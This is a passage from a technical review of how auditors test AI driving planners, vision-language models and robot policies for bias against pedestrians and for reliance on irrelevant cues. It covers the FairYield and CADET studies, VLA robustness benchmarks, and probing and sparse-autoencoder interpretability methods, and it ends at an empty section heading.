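Qwen-3's 31-point gap is the difference in stop rate between texts that call the pedestrian female and texts that give no gender. The stop rate for men lies between the two, so the gap between women and men is smaller. Some of the 31 points may come from mentioning gender at all. A control sentence, such as one about a green jacket, would show how much any added detail changes the stop rate, but FairYield doesn't include one.

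Among the disability labels, Qwen-3 stopped most often for "unclear", "able-bodied", "normal" and "nondisabled", and least often for "paralysed", "nonspeaking" and "ADHD". The label "unclear" is close to a neutral control, because it adds words without adding a trait. Merely mentioning disability therefore doesn't make the model drive on, and its decision depends on which disability the text names.

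However, "paralysed" is a poor test of prejudice. The scenes describe people about to cross, most of them presumably on foot. A paralysed person can cross in a wheelchair, but a description that mentions walking and no wheelchair is contradictory. The model might resolve the contradiction by treating the person as stationary, in which case the car has no reason to stop. All four models stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians, which either prejudice or this reading of the scene would explain.

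That explanation doesn't work for "nonspeaking" or "ADHD", because neither prevents anyone from walking into the road, and neither seems to justify driving on, however the scene is read. These labels are better evidence of an objectionable criterion than the 10% figure. An auditor could separate the explanations by first asking the model whether the pedestrian will enter the road, and then asking about stopping.

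A car's camera doesn't give the model the word "Muslim", and ADHD isn't visible at all. But a model that describes the image may add unrequested personal details. Qwen-3-VL mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times in 3,346 descriptions, even though the prompt told it to use no other words for pedestrians.

The effect on the road would depend on how often the detail appears. If the descriptions mention a woman's gender 8% of the time, and each mention lowers the chance of stopping from 92% to 61%, her overall chance of getting the car to stop falls by about 2.5 percentage points. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering out personal details before the decision. A filter could easily remove the word "woman", but it would be harder to catch a phrase like "a pedestrian in a long dress", which suggests gender without stating it.

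### Guesses about the person in the picture

Every comparison in the image test uses images for which the model had already answered that the pedestrian meant to cross and that the car had to stop. Yet when the researchers then asked whether the car should stop, the median stop rates were surprisingly low, at 1 to 30%. Models that answer so inconsistently are not fit to drive, and the differences between groups may partly reflect incidental factors that change an almost arbitrary answer.

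The test also can't show that a personal trait caused the model's answer. A photograph taken at dusk could lead a model to guess that the pedestrian has dark skin, and also make the need to stop less obvious. The stop rate for "very dark" skin would then be low even if lightening the person's skin didn't change the model's answer. The two preliminary questions only partly guard against this. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the test compares predicted groups, which may differ from people's actual groups, and that the surroundings may influence the result.

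Some of the most striking figures probably rest on few images. SPHINX stopped for 21% of pedestrians it labelled Indian and 20% of those it labelled Black. Only the rate for Black pedestrians was significantly higher than the 10% for White pedestrians, so the model must have used the label "Indian" much less often. LLaVA-NeXT's 50% may also rest on few images.

The image results give only limited support to the idea that models inherit the bias of American drivers. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped more often for people it classified as fair-skinned than for those it classified as very dark-skinned, which fits that idea, but it also stopped slightly more often for "brown" people than for those in the lighter "medium" category. SPHINX stopped twice as often for Black pedestrians as for White ones. The researchers did not trace either model's differences to anything in the training data.

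Yoldas and colleagues want future work to apply the stricter "All Else Being Equal" design to images. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) offers a way to do this by instructing an image editor to change the face to match one of ten race and gender groups while keeping clothing, body shape, pose and background the same. A female face on a body that looks male could confuse a model, so the study compares edits that match the original body with edits that don't. The average gender gaps remained. In driving footage, however, the face is often too small for such an edit to have much effect.

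### Robots that act on a label

A robot that fetches things or greets visitors may also rely on a language model to choose its next action. In a method called SayCan, the robot has a fixed list of actions, each with a short description $l$. Given an instruction $i$, the language model computes how probable each description is as a continuation of the text, and that probability helps determine which action the robot takes:

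$$l^*=\arg\max_{l}\;p(l\mid i).$$

The full method also multiplies this by the chance that the robot can carry out the action. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, assumed that this chance was the same for every action and changed only the description of the person. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B on 16 tasks, including deciding how far to stand from someone, whom to rescue first and whom to ask for help.

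Some results match familiar prejudices. When the prompt described the robot as a security patrol, Mistral gave "high risk" a probability of at least 70% for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind people in a manufacturing task. It was also more likely to ask a nondisabled person to cook dinner than a person with almost any disability. In the rescue task, however, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to people described as White or able-bodied.

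The tests give the model almost nothing to go on except a label for the person. If a prompt asks for the risk level of "an Iraqi person" without saying what the person is doing, any difference in ratings between people has to come from the label. This shows which associations the model falls back on, but not how much they would matter alongside real evidence, such as a visitor's valid pass. FairYield is more realistic in this respect because its labels appear alongside a description of the traffic.

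Azeem and colleagues also found that different words for the same people could produce opposite results. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person's office would be dirty, but not a "Romani" person's. In a hotel, it prioritized helping a White guest over an "African-American" one, but a "Black" guest over a White one. A robot that sees people through a camera doesn't receive these labels unless another component supplies them, so the results don't automatically apply to it.

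Lindahl (2025) wrote, in announcing the paper's journal publication for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, that robots powered by popular AI models are unsafe for general-purpose use. The paper also reports that models approved dangerous commands, which is a separate reason for concern. Its discrimination tests measured the probabilities that two small or now outdated models assigned to text, and involved no robots. The results are a good reason to keep personal labels out of a robot's prompts, but weaker evidence about how any particular robot behaves.

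The evidence on care robots is even less closely tied to behaviour. In *Encoding Inequity*, Korpan (2025) told ChatGPT-4o that it was a caregiving robot for a certain kind of person and asked it to describe its characteristics, responsibilities and a typical scenario. Across 138 labels, descriptions for disabled people had a lower average sentiment score (0.125), which software computes from how positive the wording is, than those grouped by age or by race and nationality (both 0.153). A description of a robot that cares for someone with dementia should probably mention confusion and falls, which could lower the score without making the care worse. A fairer test would hold the person's needs fixed and compare what the robot does.

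### Crash dilemmas

Researchers have asked language models to choose who gets hurt in unavoidable crashes. *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 13,122 versions of one emergency. A car's brakes fail, and it must either swerve into a barrier, which endangers its passengers, or hit the pedestrians ahead. The versions differ in the number of people in each group, the share who are women, the share who are aged 5 to 29, the risk of death, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

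GPT-4o Mini and Mistral-Large chose to save the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo almost every time. Only GPT-4 varied its answers enough for a meaningful statistical model, and it favoured women both as passengers and as pedestrians. Replacing male passengers with female ones multiplied the odds of saving the passengers by $e^{1.161}\approx3.2$, while replacing male pedestrians with female ones multiplied those odds by $e^{-0.769}\approx0.46$.

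Gender usually has little effect on GPT-4's choices. In one example, GPT-4 must choose between saving four passengers with a 40% risk of death and four pedestrians with a 60% risk. Everyone is male, half of each group is young, and the pedestrians' behaviour is set to whichever value favours the passengers. Even then, under the fitted model, the chance that GPT-4 saves the passengers is only 0.5%, or 1.6% if the passengers are all women.

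Such preferences are directly relevant to the German and EU bans on weighing lives, but not to how a car behaves at an ordinary crossing. In the dilemma, saving one group means harming the other, whereas a car that stops for someone at the kerb loses only a few seconds. At a crossing, the car has to estimate whether the person intends to cross and determine when to start braking. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their two-way choices leave out road users' intentions and moral decisions in low-risk traffic. GPT-4o nearly always saved the pedestrians in the dilemma and nearly always stopped in FairYield, but because both results are so close to 100%, they can't show whether a preference carries over from one situation to the other.

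Some dilemma studies also score models against a standard that conflicts with the law. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much each of nine factors, including age, gender and social status, changes a model's choices. It then scores the model by how closely these effects match those found in the Moral Machine, a large online survey of crash dilemmas. Participants in that survey preferred to save the young, so a model that ignored age, as German law requires, would lose points on that factor.

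### Models trained to drive

*AutoTrust* (Xing, Hua and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing models trained for driving. It compared two general-purpose models with four trained to answer questions about driving scenes. One test put a sentence about the driver's gender, age or race before an unrelated question, such as what colour a traffic light is. The correct answer never depends on the driver, so this is a fair all-else-equal test. For most models, accuracy varied less with the driver's gender than with age or race.

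A model called Dolphins showed the largest gaps in accuracy by the driver's age and race. The gaps may be larger for age and race than for gender simply because age and race have more labels, and the gap between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups. The car's brand also changed the accuracy, so some of the variation could be a general sensitivity to irrelevant words.

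In a second test, the models answered questions about pedestrians and cyclists in real images, such as whether a person was riding a bicycle. The general-purpose models were less accurate for people who weren't White. Among the models trained on driving, one did worse on Asian people, Dolphins did worse on White people, and a third performed about equally across groups. These comparisons involve different people in different photographs, so distance or lighting could explain some of the gaps. A wrong answer about a bicycle also doesn't show that the car would brake late, and Xing and colleagues note that they mainly tested perception, not planning.

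There seems to be no published test of how a car in service, or a VLA that outputs trajectories, responds to pedestrians' personal traits. Yang and colleagues tested three driving VLAs, but they changed whether a pedestrian was present, not the pedestrian's traits. For robot arms, *RoboView-Bias* (2025) varies object colour and camera viewpoint.

FairYield's results are only weak evidence of what such a test would find, because training on driving logs could weaken an association that a model learned from text, or add one from the human drivers in the logs. The three VLAs that Yang and colleagues tested have public weights, so an outside researcher could run the test without the developers' help, but would first need to find enough frames in which the model brakes for a person at all.

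## Can an audit find reliance on objects that should not matter?

An auditor who suspects that a policy responds to skin tone knows which feature to edit. Reliance on irrelevant objects is harder to test, because a street contains hundreds of things that have no bearing on when to brake, and any of them may have coincided with braking in the training data. The auditor needs a way to find the objects the policy relies on without knowing in advance which ones to suspect.

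### Braking because the brake light is on

Suppose engineers train a network to copy a driver from images that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can reproduce the recorded braking almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, without learning anything about pedestrians. It fails when it drives by itself, because the light then comes on only after the network has braked. If the dashboard were hidden during training, the network would have to learn from the road.

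The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion means that an imitator learns a cue that accompanies the expert's action instead of the action's cause. Testing the network on more recordings doesn't reveal the error, because the light and the braking coincide in those too. In one experiment, de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous move as a symbol on the screen of the video game Pong. A network that saw the symbol predicted unseen expert moves better than one that didn't, but scored worse when it played.

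In a driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, one of two otherwise identical networks received the car's recent path as an extra input. That network predicted the recorded driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions.

An auditor can easily test a single suspicious cue by editing the image so that the light is on while the road is empty, then checking whether the policy brakes. But 20 possible cues allow more than a million combinations. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any combination, then found the right one by letting the network drive or by asking the expert what to do. This method helps with training a policy but not with auditing a finished one.

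### The car's own speed

The best-documented misleading cue in driving is the car's own motion. A car that is moving or stopped at a red light will usually be doing the same a second later. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that policies trained on such data sometimes stopped and never moved again, and that this happened more often with more training data. A policy can also fail to stop, which is more dangerous. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a policy that brakes late or not at all for a pedestrian because it tends to repeat its previous action.

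Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network that received the car's motion and a route instruction but no camera images. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, its plans were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The average was 0.37 metres for VAD and 0.46 metres for UniAD, two well-known planners that use cameras as well as the car's motion.

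When the researchers blanked all of VAD's cameras, it could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. A false speed reading of 100 metres per second had a far larger effect, putting the plan off by 113 metres after one second, 206 after two and 306 after three. A car at that speed covers 100 metres every second, so VAD seems to have done little more than project the reported speed forward.

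Standard accuracy scores miss this reliance because they average the distance between the policy's path and the human driver's over recordings in which the human mostly kept driving as before. In nuScenes, 73.9% of the data is straight driving. The few frames in which somebody steps into the road barely affect the average.

Speed is relevant to driving, since a car can't plan a stop without knowing how fast it is going. It becomes a problem when a policy relies on it instead of what the cameras show, and the training method influences whether that happens. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that information about the car's own motion lowered a network's score on a driving benchmark by about one point when the network learned by imitation. The same information raised the network's score by almost 12 points when it learned by reinforcement in closed loop, perhaps because a policy that ignores the road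 then crashes during training.

Newer benchmarks reduce the problem but don't remove it. NAVSIM simulates four seconds of driving and scores collisions, progress and staying on the road. A network given only the car's motion and the route instruction scores 66.4 out of 100, and a leading camera-based planner scores 93.7. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced that planner's camera input with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner still scored 91.1, although its only information about surrounding traffic was what the car's own motion implied. The drop was much larger on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. These results show that a planner can do well on NAVSIM without reacting to traffic, but not that camera-based planners ignore it.

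In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a current model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They removed one input at a time from scenes that NVIDIA classes as unusual, such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic. Removing the record of the car's recent motion shifted its planned position along the road about 12 times as far as blanking the cameras did. Both edits produce unnatural inputs, so the exact ratio may not mean much.

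In simulated streets with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the model's plans ran into the obstacle. On recorded drives with a stationary object ahead, 2.5% did. Most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, and human drivers rarely have to brake for something stationary in their path. Cercola and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in which the car ahead stopped. In 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the car in 13. Reliance on its own speed may partly explain why Alpamayo 1.5 was among the six policies that rarely avoided pedestrians in the Check-Up.

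### How CADET flags an object

Guo and colleagues designed CADET to detect whether a trained planner relies on irrelevant objects, without retraining it. The method needs white-box access and a planner that holds one internal vector for each detected object.

The auditor runs the planner on a frame and saves the plan. She then replaces one object's vector with zeros, reruns the planning part of the network, and measures how far the plan moves. She repeats this for every object $i$ to get its displacement $r_i$, then divides by the largest displacement in the frame to get the object's influence, $I_i=r_i/\max_j r_j$. This avoids the editing traces left by painting a pedestrian out of a photograph, though a vector of zeros may itself disturb the planner.

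Influence alone can't identify a shortcut, because a car directly ahead ought to have a lot of it. The second step therefore estimates from geometry whether the object could matter:

$$\rho_i=c_i\cdot\max(\pi_i,\tau_i)\cdot\omega_i .$$

$c_i$ is the detector's confidence, and $\pi_i$ measures how much the object, or its predicted path, overlaps the strip of road the car is about to use. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the type of object, which might be higher for pedestrians. None of these depends on what happened to coincide with braking in the planner's training data.

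CADET combines the two estimates in a score:

$$\mathrm{PCR}_i=I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i).$$

The term $\sigma_i$ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and $\lambda$ sets how much this variation counts in the score. A hard gate then sets the score to zero for any object with $\rho_i\geq0.6$. CADET flags any object that still scores above 0.5.

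The influence and $\rho$ values in this table are averages from SpurGen, an artificial benchmark that Guo and colleagues built. The scores do not include $\sigma$.

| Object | Influence $I$ | Could it matter? $\rho$ | $I(1-\rho)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 | Gate sets it to 0 |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | Gate sets it to 0 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
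| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |

The mailbox has more influence than the car or the pedestrian but almost no physical way to affect the drive. The gate can change a verdict only when $\sigma$ raises the score, because without $\sigma$ an object with $\rho$ of 0.6 or more can score at most 0.4. Guo and colleagues' audits of single frames provided no data for $\sigma$. A separate simulation of 2,000 objects did include $\sigma$, and CADET's detection rate for shortcuts that operate only in some conditions rose from 19% to 77%.

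### How well it works

SpurGen contains 400 scenes and a simple hand-written planner with two deliberate shortcuts. The planner brakes for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. Since Guo and colleagues know every shortcut, they can count how many CADET finds. Its precision was 0.95, meaning that 95% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts, and its recall was 0.89, meaning that it found 89% of them. The F1 score combines the two:

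$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.95\times0.89}{0.95+0.89}=0.92 .$$

The next-best method, which flags objects by influence alone, scored 0.50. It found slightly more shortcuts, but about two-thirds of the objects it flagged were false alarms, including cars and pedestrians that the policy should react to. Geometry alone scored 0.31 because it flags every tree.

This comparison favours CADET. The hand-written planner's legitimate reasons to brake are vehicles in or entering its path, especially those close to a collision, and $\rho$ measures nearly the same thing. A trained network may brake for good reasons that $\rho$ doesn't capture. Even on SpurGen, F1 fell to 0.61 for a version of the planner with weaker shortcuts.

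Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a real pretrained planner, on 81 frames containing 4,016 detected objects. Removing an object that could matter changed the plan by 4.6% on average, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. The ratio is 9.5 when calculated from the unrounded figures, which suggests that the planner mostly responds to objects that could matter.

They add that the most influential irrelevant object in a frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. However, this compares the largest effect among about 40 irrelevant objects with the average effect of a relevant one, so some of the similarity comes from picking the largest.

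Removing all the irrelevant objects at once changed the plan by 11.3%, apparently on the same scale. After CADET masked the objects it flagged, removing the remaining irrelevant ones still changed the plan by 10.4%. Unless the zeros themselves cause most of this change, SparseDrive relies a little on each of many irrelevant objects, which CADET could miss because it scores objects one at a time. Guo and colleagues list a test for groups of objects as future work.

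CADET also has the opposite problem of flagging objects that barely affect the plan, because the most influential object in a frame always has an influence of 1, however little the plan moved. If the only object near an empty road is a bicycle chained to a fence, CADET will flag it even if it shifts the plan by only a millimetre. An auditor should therefore report how many metres the plan moved next to the influence score.

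### A stability test that was circular

CADET can also mask the flagged objects while the car drives, as a repair. Guo and colleagues noticed that it is circular to test this repair by deleting the objects with a low $\rho$ and checking that the plan stays the same. A repair that masks every object with a low $\rho$ leaves nothing for the test to delete, so it gets a perfect score whether or not the planner relied on those objects. One such repair scored exactly 1.00 on all four versions of the hand-written planner.

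Guo and colleagues replaced the circular test with two others. One deletes objects that SpurGen's settings place well clear of the road, without using $\rho$, and the other inserts a new irrelevant object. On the insertion test, the original planner scored 0.82 for stability, and CADET's repair raised this to 0.97 by masking 13% of objects. The crude repair scored 0.99 but masked 67%, so a stability score means little without the share of objects masked. For SparseDrive, they had only the circular test, on which the repair raised stability from 0.887 to 0.896.

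### Why unequal treatment of pedestrians would pass

CADET removes a whole object, so it can't show which of the object's properties the planner responded to. Codevilla's team noticed that their policy reacted better to vehicles of common models and colours. CADET wouldn't flag reliance on an irrelevant feature such as a car's colour, because the car itself is a relevant object.

The same limit applies to protected attributes. Suppose two pedestrians stand in the same place in the road, each with a $\rho$ of 0.82, and the planner gives the second less room. The first has an influence of 0.74 and the second 0.37, so their scores before the gate are 0.13 and 0.07. The gate sets both scores to zero, and the planner passes the audit. Even before the gate, the pedestrian treated worse has the lower score, because CADET looks for objects with too much influence and this pedestrian has too little.

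CADET can also mistake a pedestrian waiting at the kerb for a shortcut. In the SparseDrive audit, the relevant strip of road extends two metres to either side of the car's path. A pedestrian standing still three metres from the centre of the path is outside the strip and not on course for a collision, so her $\rho$ is about zero by the formula. If the planner slows for her and her influence is 0.6, CADET flags her as a shortcut, and its repair would remove her from the plan. Every pedestrian in the Portland experiments started at the kerb.

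An auditor could still compare the displacements $r_i$ between groups of pedestrians at similar positions and speeds, although the groups might differ in other ways. To isolate skin tone, she would need matched pairs. She would also have to edit the image to test for reliance on a building facade or a shadow, because the planner has no object vector for either.

### The colour of a block

The colour of a block should not affect how a robot arm picks it up, unless the instruction mentions colour. *RoboView-Bias* tests whether colour and camera position affect success, using 2,127 simulated versions of a single grasping task. They cover 141 colours, 21 camera poses, 9 smaller variations in camera angle and 9 camera distances. The main tests vary one of these and keep the others at a standard value. The bias coefficient for colour is the standard deviation of the success rates across colours,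 divided by the mean success rate.

A VLA called π0 succeeded in 54% of the colour tests and had a bias coefficient of 38%. MOKA, in which a vision-language model makes the plan and other modules locate the object and move the arm, succeeded in 23% and had a coefficient of 139%.

These coefficients are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The researchers ran each version five times. If π0 had exactly the same 54% chance with every colour, its success rates would still vary, with a coefficient of about

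$$\frac{\sqrt{0.54\times0.46/5}}{0.54}\approx 41\% .$$

The measured 38% is therefore not evidence that colour affects π0's performance. The same calculation gives 82% for MOKA, far below the measured 139%. The calculation is only a rough check because it assumes independent runs and equally difficult set-ups. Averages over groups of colours provide better evidence, and they show that all the systems did worse with grey and white objects than with objects in strong colours such as red.

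Part of MOKA's sensitivity came from the handoff between its modules. The vision-language model described the same object as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block", and a separate detector had to find the object from that description. Adding a step that rewrote the instruction to clearly identify the object cut MOKA's bias coefficient by 54.5%.

### Seven kinds of disturbance

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of changes. It took LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which many models succeed almost every time, and varied the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. The benchmark has 10,030 tasks. This table gives success rates from the initial analysis, in per cent.

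| Model | Original | Background | Lighting | Layout | Camera | Arm's starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 0.3 | 30.2 |

The background is the clearest irrelevant feature here, and changing it affects WorldVLA a lot but OpenVLA-OFT only a little. Changing the camera viewpoint moves everything in the image, so a model that fails this test has not learned to adjust for viewpoint, which is different from treating viewpoint as a reason to act. Success rates also don't capture changes in movement that don't cause a failure.

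Models have improved since. Fei and colleagues raised one model's success under camera changes from 56% to 93% by training it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across the whole benchmark, but changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements remain unsolved.

### When habit overrides the instruction

Several of the models Fei and colleagues tested coped well when unfamiliar objects appeared on the table but often failed when the target moved, which suggests they had memorised where to reach. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three models no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the tasks, π0.5 (a successor to π0) 51.7%, and π0 18.5%. In many LIBERO scenes, the training demonstrations cover so few tasks that a model can infer what to do from the scene alone. In a set of tasks that share one scene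 and differ mainly in the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 10%.

A robot that succeeds without an instruction may be making a reasonable guess, which isn't necessarily a fault. The stricter test is to ask for a different object in a familiar scene. In that test, OpenVLA-OFT touched the object named in the instruction in 4.7% of trials and the object from its training task in 83.6%. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% and the training object in 65.6%.

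Fang and colleagues then removed the training-task object from one set of scenes and repeated the same instructions. On average, the three models touched the correct object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, because the training-task object was no longer drawing the arm away.

An instruction can also send a model to where an object stood in training rather than where it is now. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object on the table. Five of the six models tested reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had stood in training. To find out whether the scene or the instruction caused this, the team kept the original scene and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still reached for the original task's location. π0, a π0 variant and, usually, π0.5 reached for the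 place where the newly requested object had stood in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

π0.5 was the only model that sometimes found a moved object, in 29 of 200 trials by a strict count. Zhang and colleagues investigated why it didn't do so more often by blocking connections inside the network. When they prevented the part that handles the images from reading the instruction, the number fell to zero. When they instead prevented the part that generates movements from reading the instruction directly, it rose to 64. The model can evidently locate the named object and use that information, but a direct link from the words to a remembered place usually overrides it.

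In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct link blocked. The object was still in its training position, so the remembered location was correct.

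## What can be read from inside a driving network?

Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5 to find out why it reached for the wrong place, which they could not have learned by comparing inputs and outputs. An auditor who has a driving network's weights can run similar experiments. She may already know from matched pairs that the car brakes later for pedestrians with darker skin, but matched pairs don't show whether the delay arises in perception or in planning, and they only cover features she thought to edit. Examining the network's internal activity might help with both problems. The tools for doing this vary a lot in strength, and the most familiar one is the weakest.

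### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of the camera image by its estimated influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the steering angle would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, mapped which parts of the image affected steering in PilotNet, an early NVIDIA network that steered from a front camera. The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars. When the team tested the maps by shifting only the highlighted pixels sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background. The maps had therefore found the parts of the image that mattered for steering.

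Some other popular kinds of heat map failed a simpler check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which destroys everything a network has learned. The maps stayed nearly the same because they mostly traced the edges in the picture, so they would have looked convincing for any network.

Even a correct heat map doesn't help much in detecting whether a network responds to skin tone. If a car brakes for a pedestrian, the map highlights the pedestrian, including the face, whether the network uses the face only to detect a person or also responds to its colour. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) warn that heat maps are bad at showing properties such as hue, lighting and weather. They also found that the image-processing layers of one planner tended to produce a bright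 patch in the middle of the map that could hide the real signal.

An empty gradient map can be more informative than a filled one because it can rule out decision criteria. In a planner called iPad, Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the rear camera to the output, and removing that camera's image left the internal activity unchanged. The planner apparently ignores the rear camera, so nothing that appears only in its image can be a decision criterion. Skin tone can't be ruled out this way, because the pixels that show it also show that a person is there.

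### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a feature out of the network's activity. The auditor runs the network on many images of pedestrians, records the activity $h$ at one layer (typically a list of several hundred numbers), labels each pedestrian's skin tone, and fits

$$P(\text{dark}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} .$$

Fitting the probe changes only $w$ and $b$, not the network. If the probe then predicts skin tone in new images, the network's activity contains information about skin tone.

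A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. In the images with skin-tone labels that Li, Sarro and colleagues used, a probe that always predicts "light" would be correct 78% of the time. A probe can also memorise the person and street that appear in successive frames. To prevent this, Motzkus and Bernhard held out entire drives for testing when they probed for the car's speed and route instruction.

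It also helps to probe an untrained copy of the network. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did this with the part of π0.5 that generates movements. The probe's accuracy fell to chance, so training had produced what the probe detected. A probe for skin tone might well stay above chance, since an untrained network still passes on some information about pixel brightness.

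Researchers have used probes on driving networks for several years, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends them to a network's predictions about surrounding vehicles. But finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave five robot-arm VLAs correct, empty and altered instructions. A probe identified which kind a model had received with over 99% accuracy, yet the models often ignored the instruction, like those that Fang and colleagues tested. π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 trials when instructed not to. Detecting skin tone in a driving network with the same accuracy would likewise be weak evidence that the car brakes differently because of it.

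### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are attractive for finding criteria that nobody thought of because, unlike probes, they don't require labels or a prior suspicion. A single number in the network's activity usually mixes several unrelated features, probably because the network represents more features than it has numbers. The autoencoder is meant to separate these features.

The version that Gagvani and colleagues used computes

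$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde x,\;k)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z ,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the activity after rescaling. The first matrix turns it into a list of components. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero, and ReLU also sets any negative values to zero. The second matrix rebuilds the activity as $\hat x$, and training adjusts both matrices to bring $\hat x$ close to $\tilde x$. Here $k$ was 24 and there were 384 components, so the autoencoder had to describe every scene with at most 24 of them. The hope is that each component then comes to stand for one thing, such as a red light ahead.

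The equation does not specify what a component stands for. Researchers usually name a component after looking at the scenes in which it is most active, but the name may be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues keep a name only if, in recordings not used to choose it, the named concept is present at least 90% of the time when the component fires. A component that seems to respond to dark skin may instead respond to dusk, and new footage of dark-skinned people at noon would reveal the mistake.

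Researchers can also experiment on the components. In an ablation, they set one component to zero and let the network finish its computation. In steering, they raise or lower the component instead. If the plan changes, the network uses that component, or at least something that the intervention disturbed.

### Steering a small driving network

Gagvani and colleagues examined a small driving network that they built themselves. It receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the route instruction. It then proposes 50 trajectories and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The image can affect the plan only through a single vector of 384 numbers, so the researchers knew where to look. Large networks rarely have such a bottleneck.

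In the best-known result, groups of components matched the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction is one of the network's inputs and enters that same vector at the start, and because most of the scenes are straight driving. Accuracy was 86.4% for right turns, 92.9% for left turns and 99.8% for straight driving. These figures average to 98.3% only if straight driving makes up about 78 to 89% of the scenes, so always guessing "straight" would have scored that much. Still, the autoencoder had no labels, and it also separated slow from fast driving.

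The team then measured how much of the variation in the components came from the image. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route instructions and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The route instruction and the car's motion accounted for the remaining two-thirds. One pedestrian's skin tone could be only a tiny part of the image's 14.3%, but a small share of variance can still have a large effect on the plan. These shares also depend on the inputs the team chose.

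Gagvani and colleagues got clearer results from steering, in which they amplified each component in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. Amplifying component 137 increased braking in all 64 of its scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and amplifying component 326 moved the planned path sideways in 95% of its scenes. This is good evidence that the planner uses these components or something close to them.

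The components' names are harder to trust. Component 137 belongs to a group that is most active during fast, straight driving, in scenes with slightly less braking than average. Someone naming it after those scenes would probably call it "open road", but turning it up makes the car brake.

Gagvani and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch more generally by editing images to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, then recording which components responded. If a component becomes more active when a red light appears, amplifying it should make the car brake more. This prediction got the direction right in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a component's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect. An auditor who found a component that responds to skin tone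 would therefore know very little about how it affects the car's driving until she amplified it and measured the result. All of these tests were open-loop.

### Removing three components

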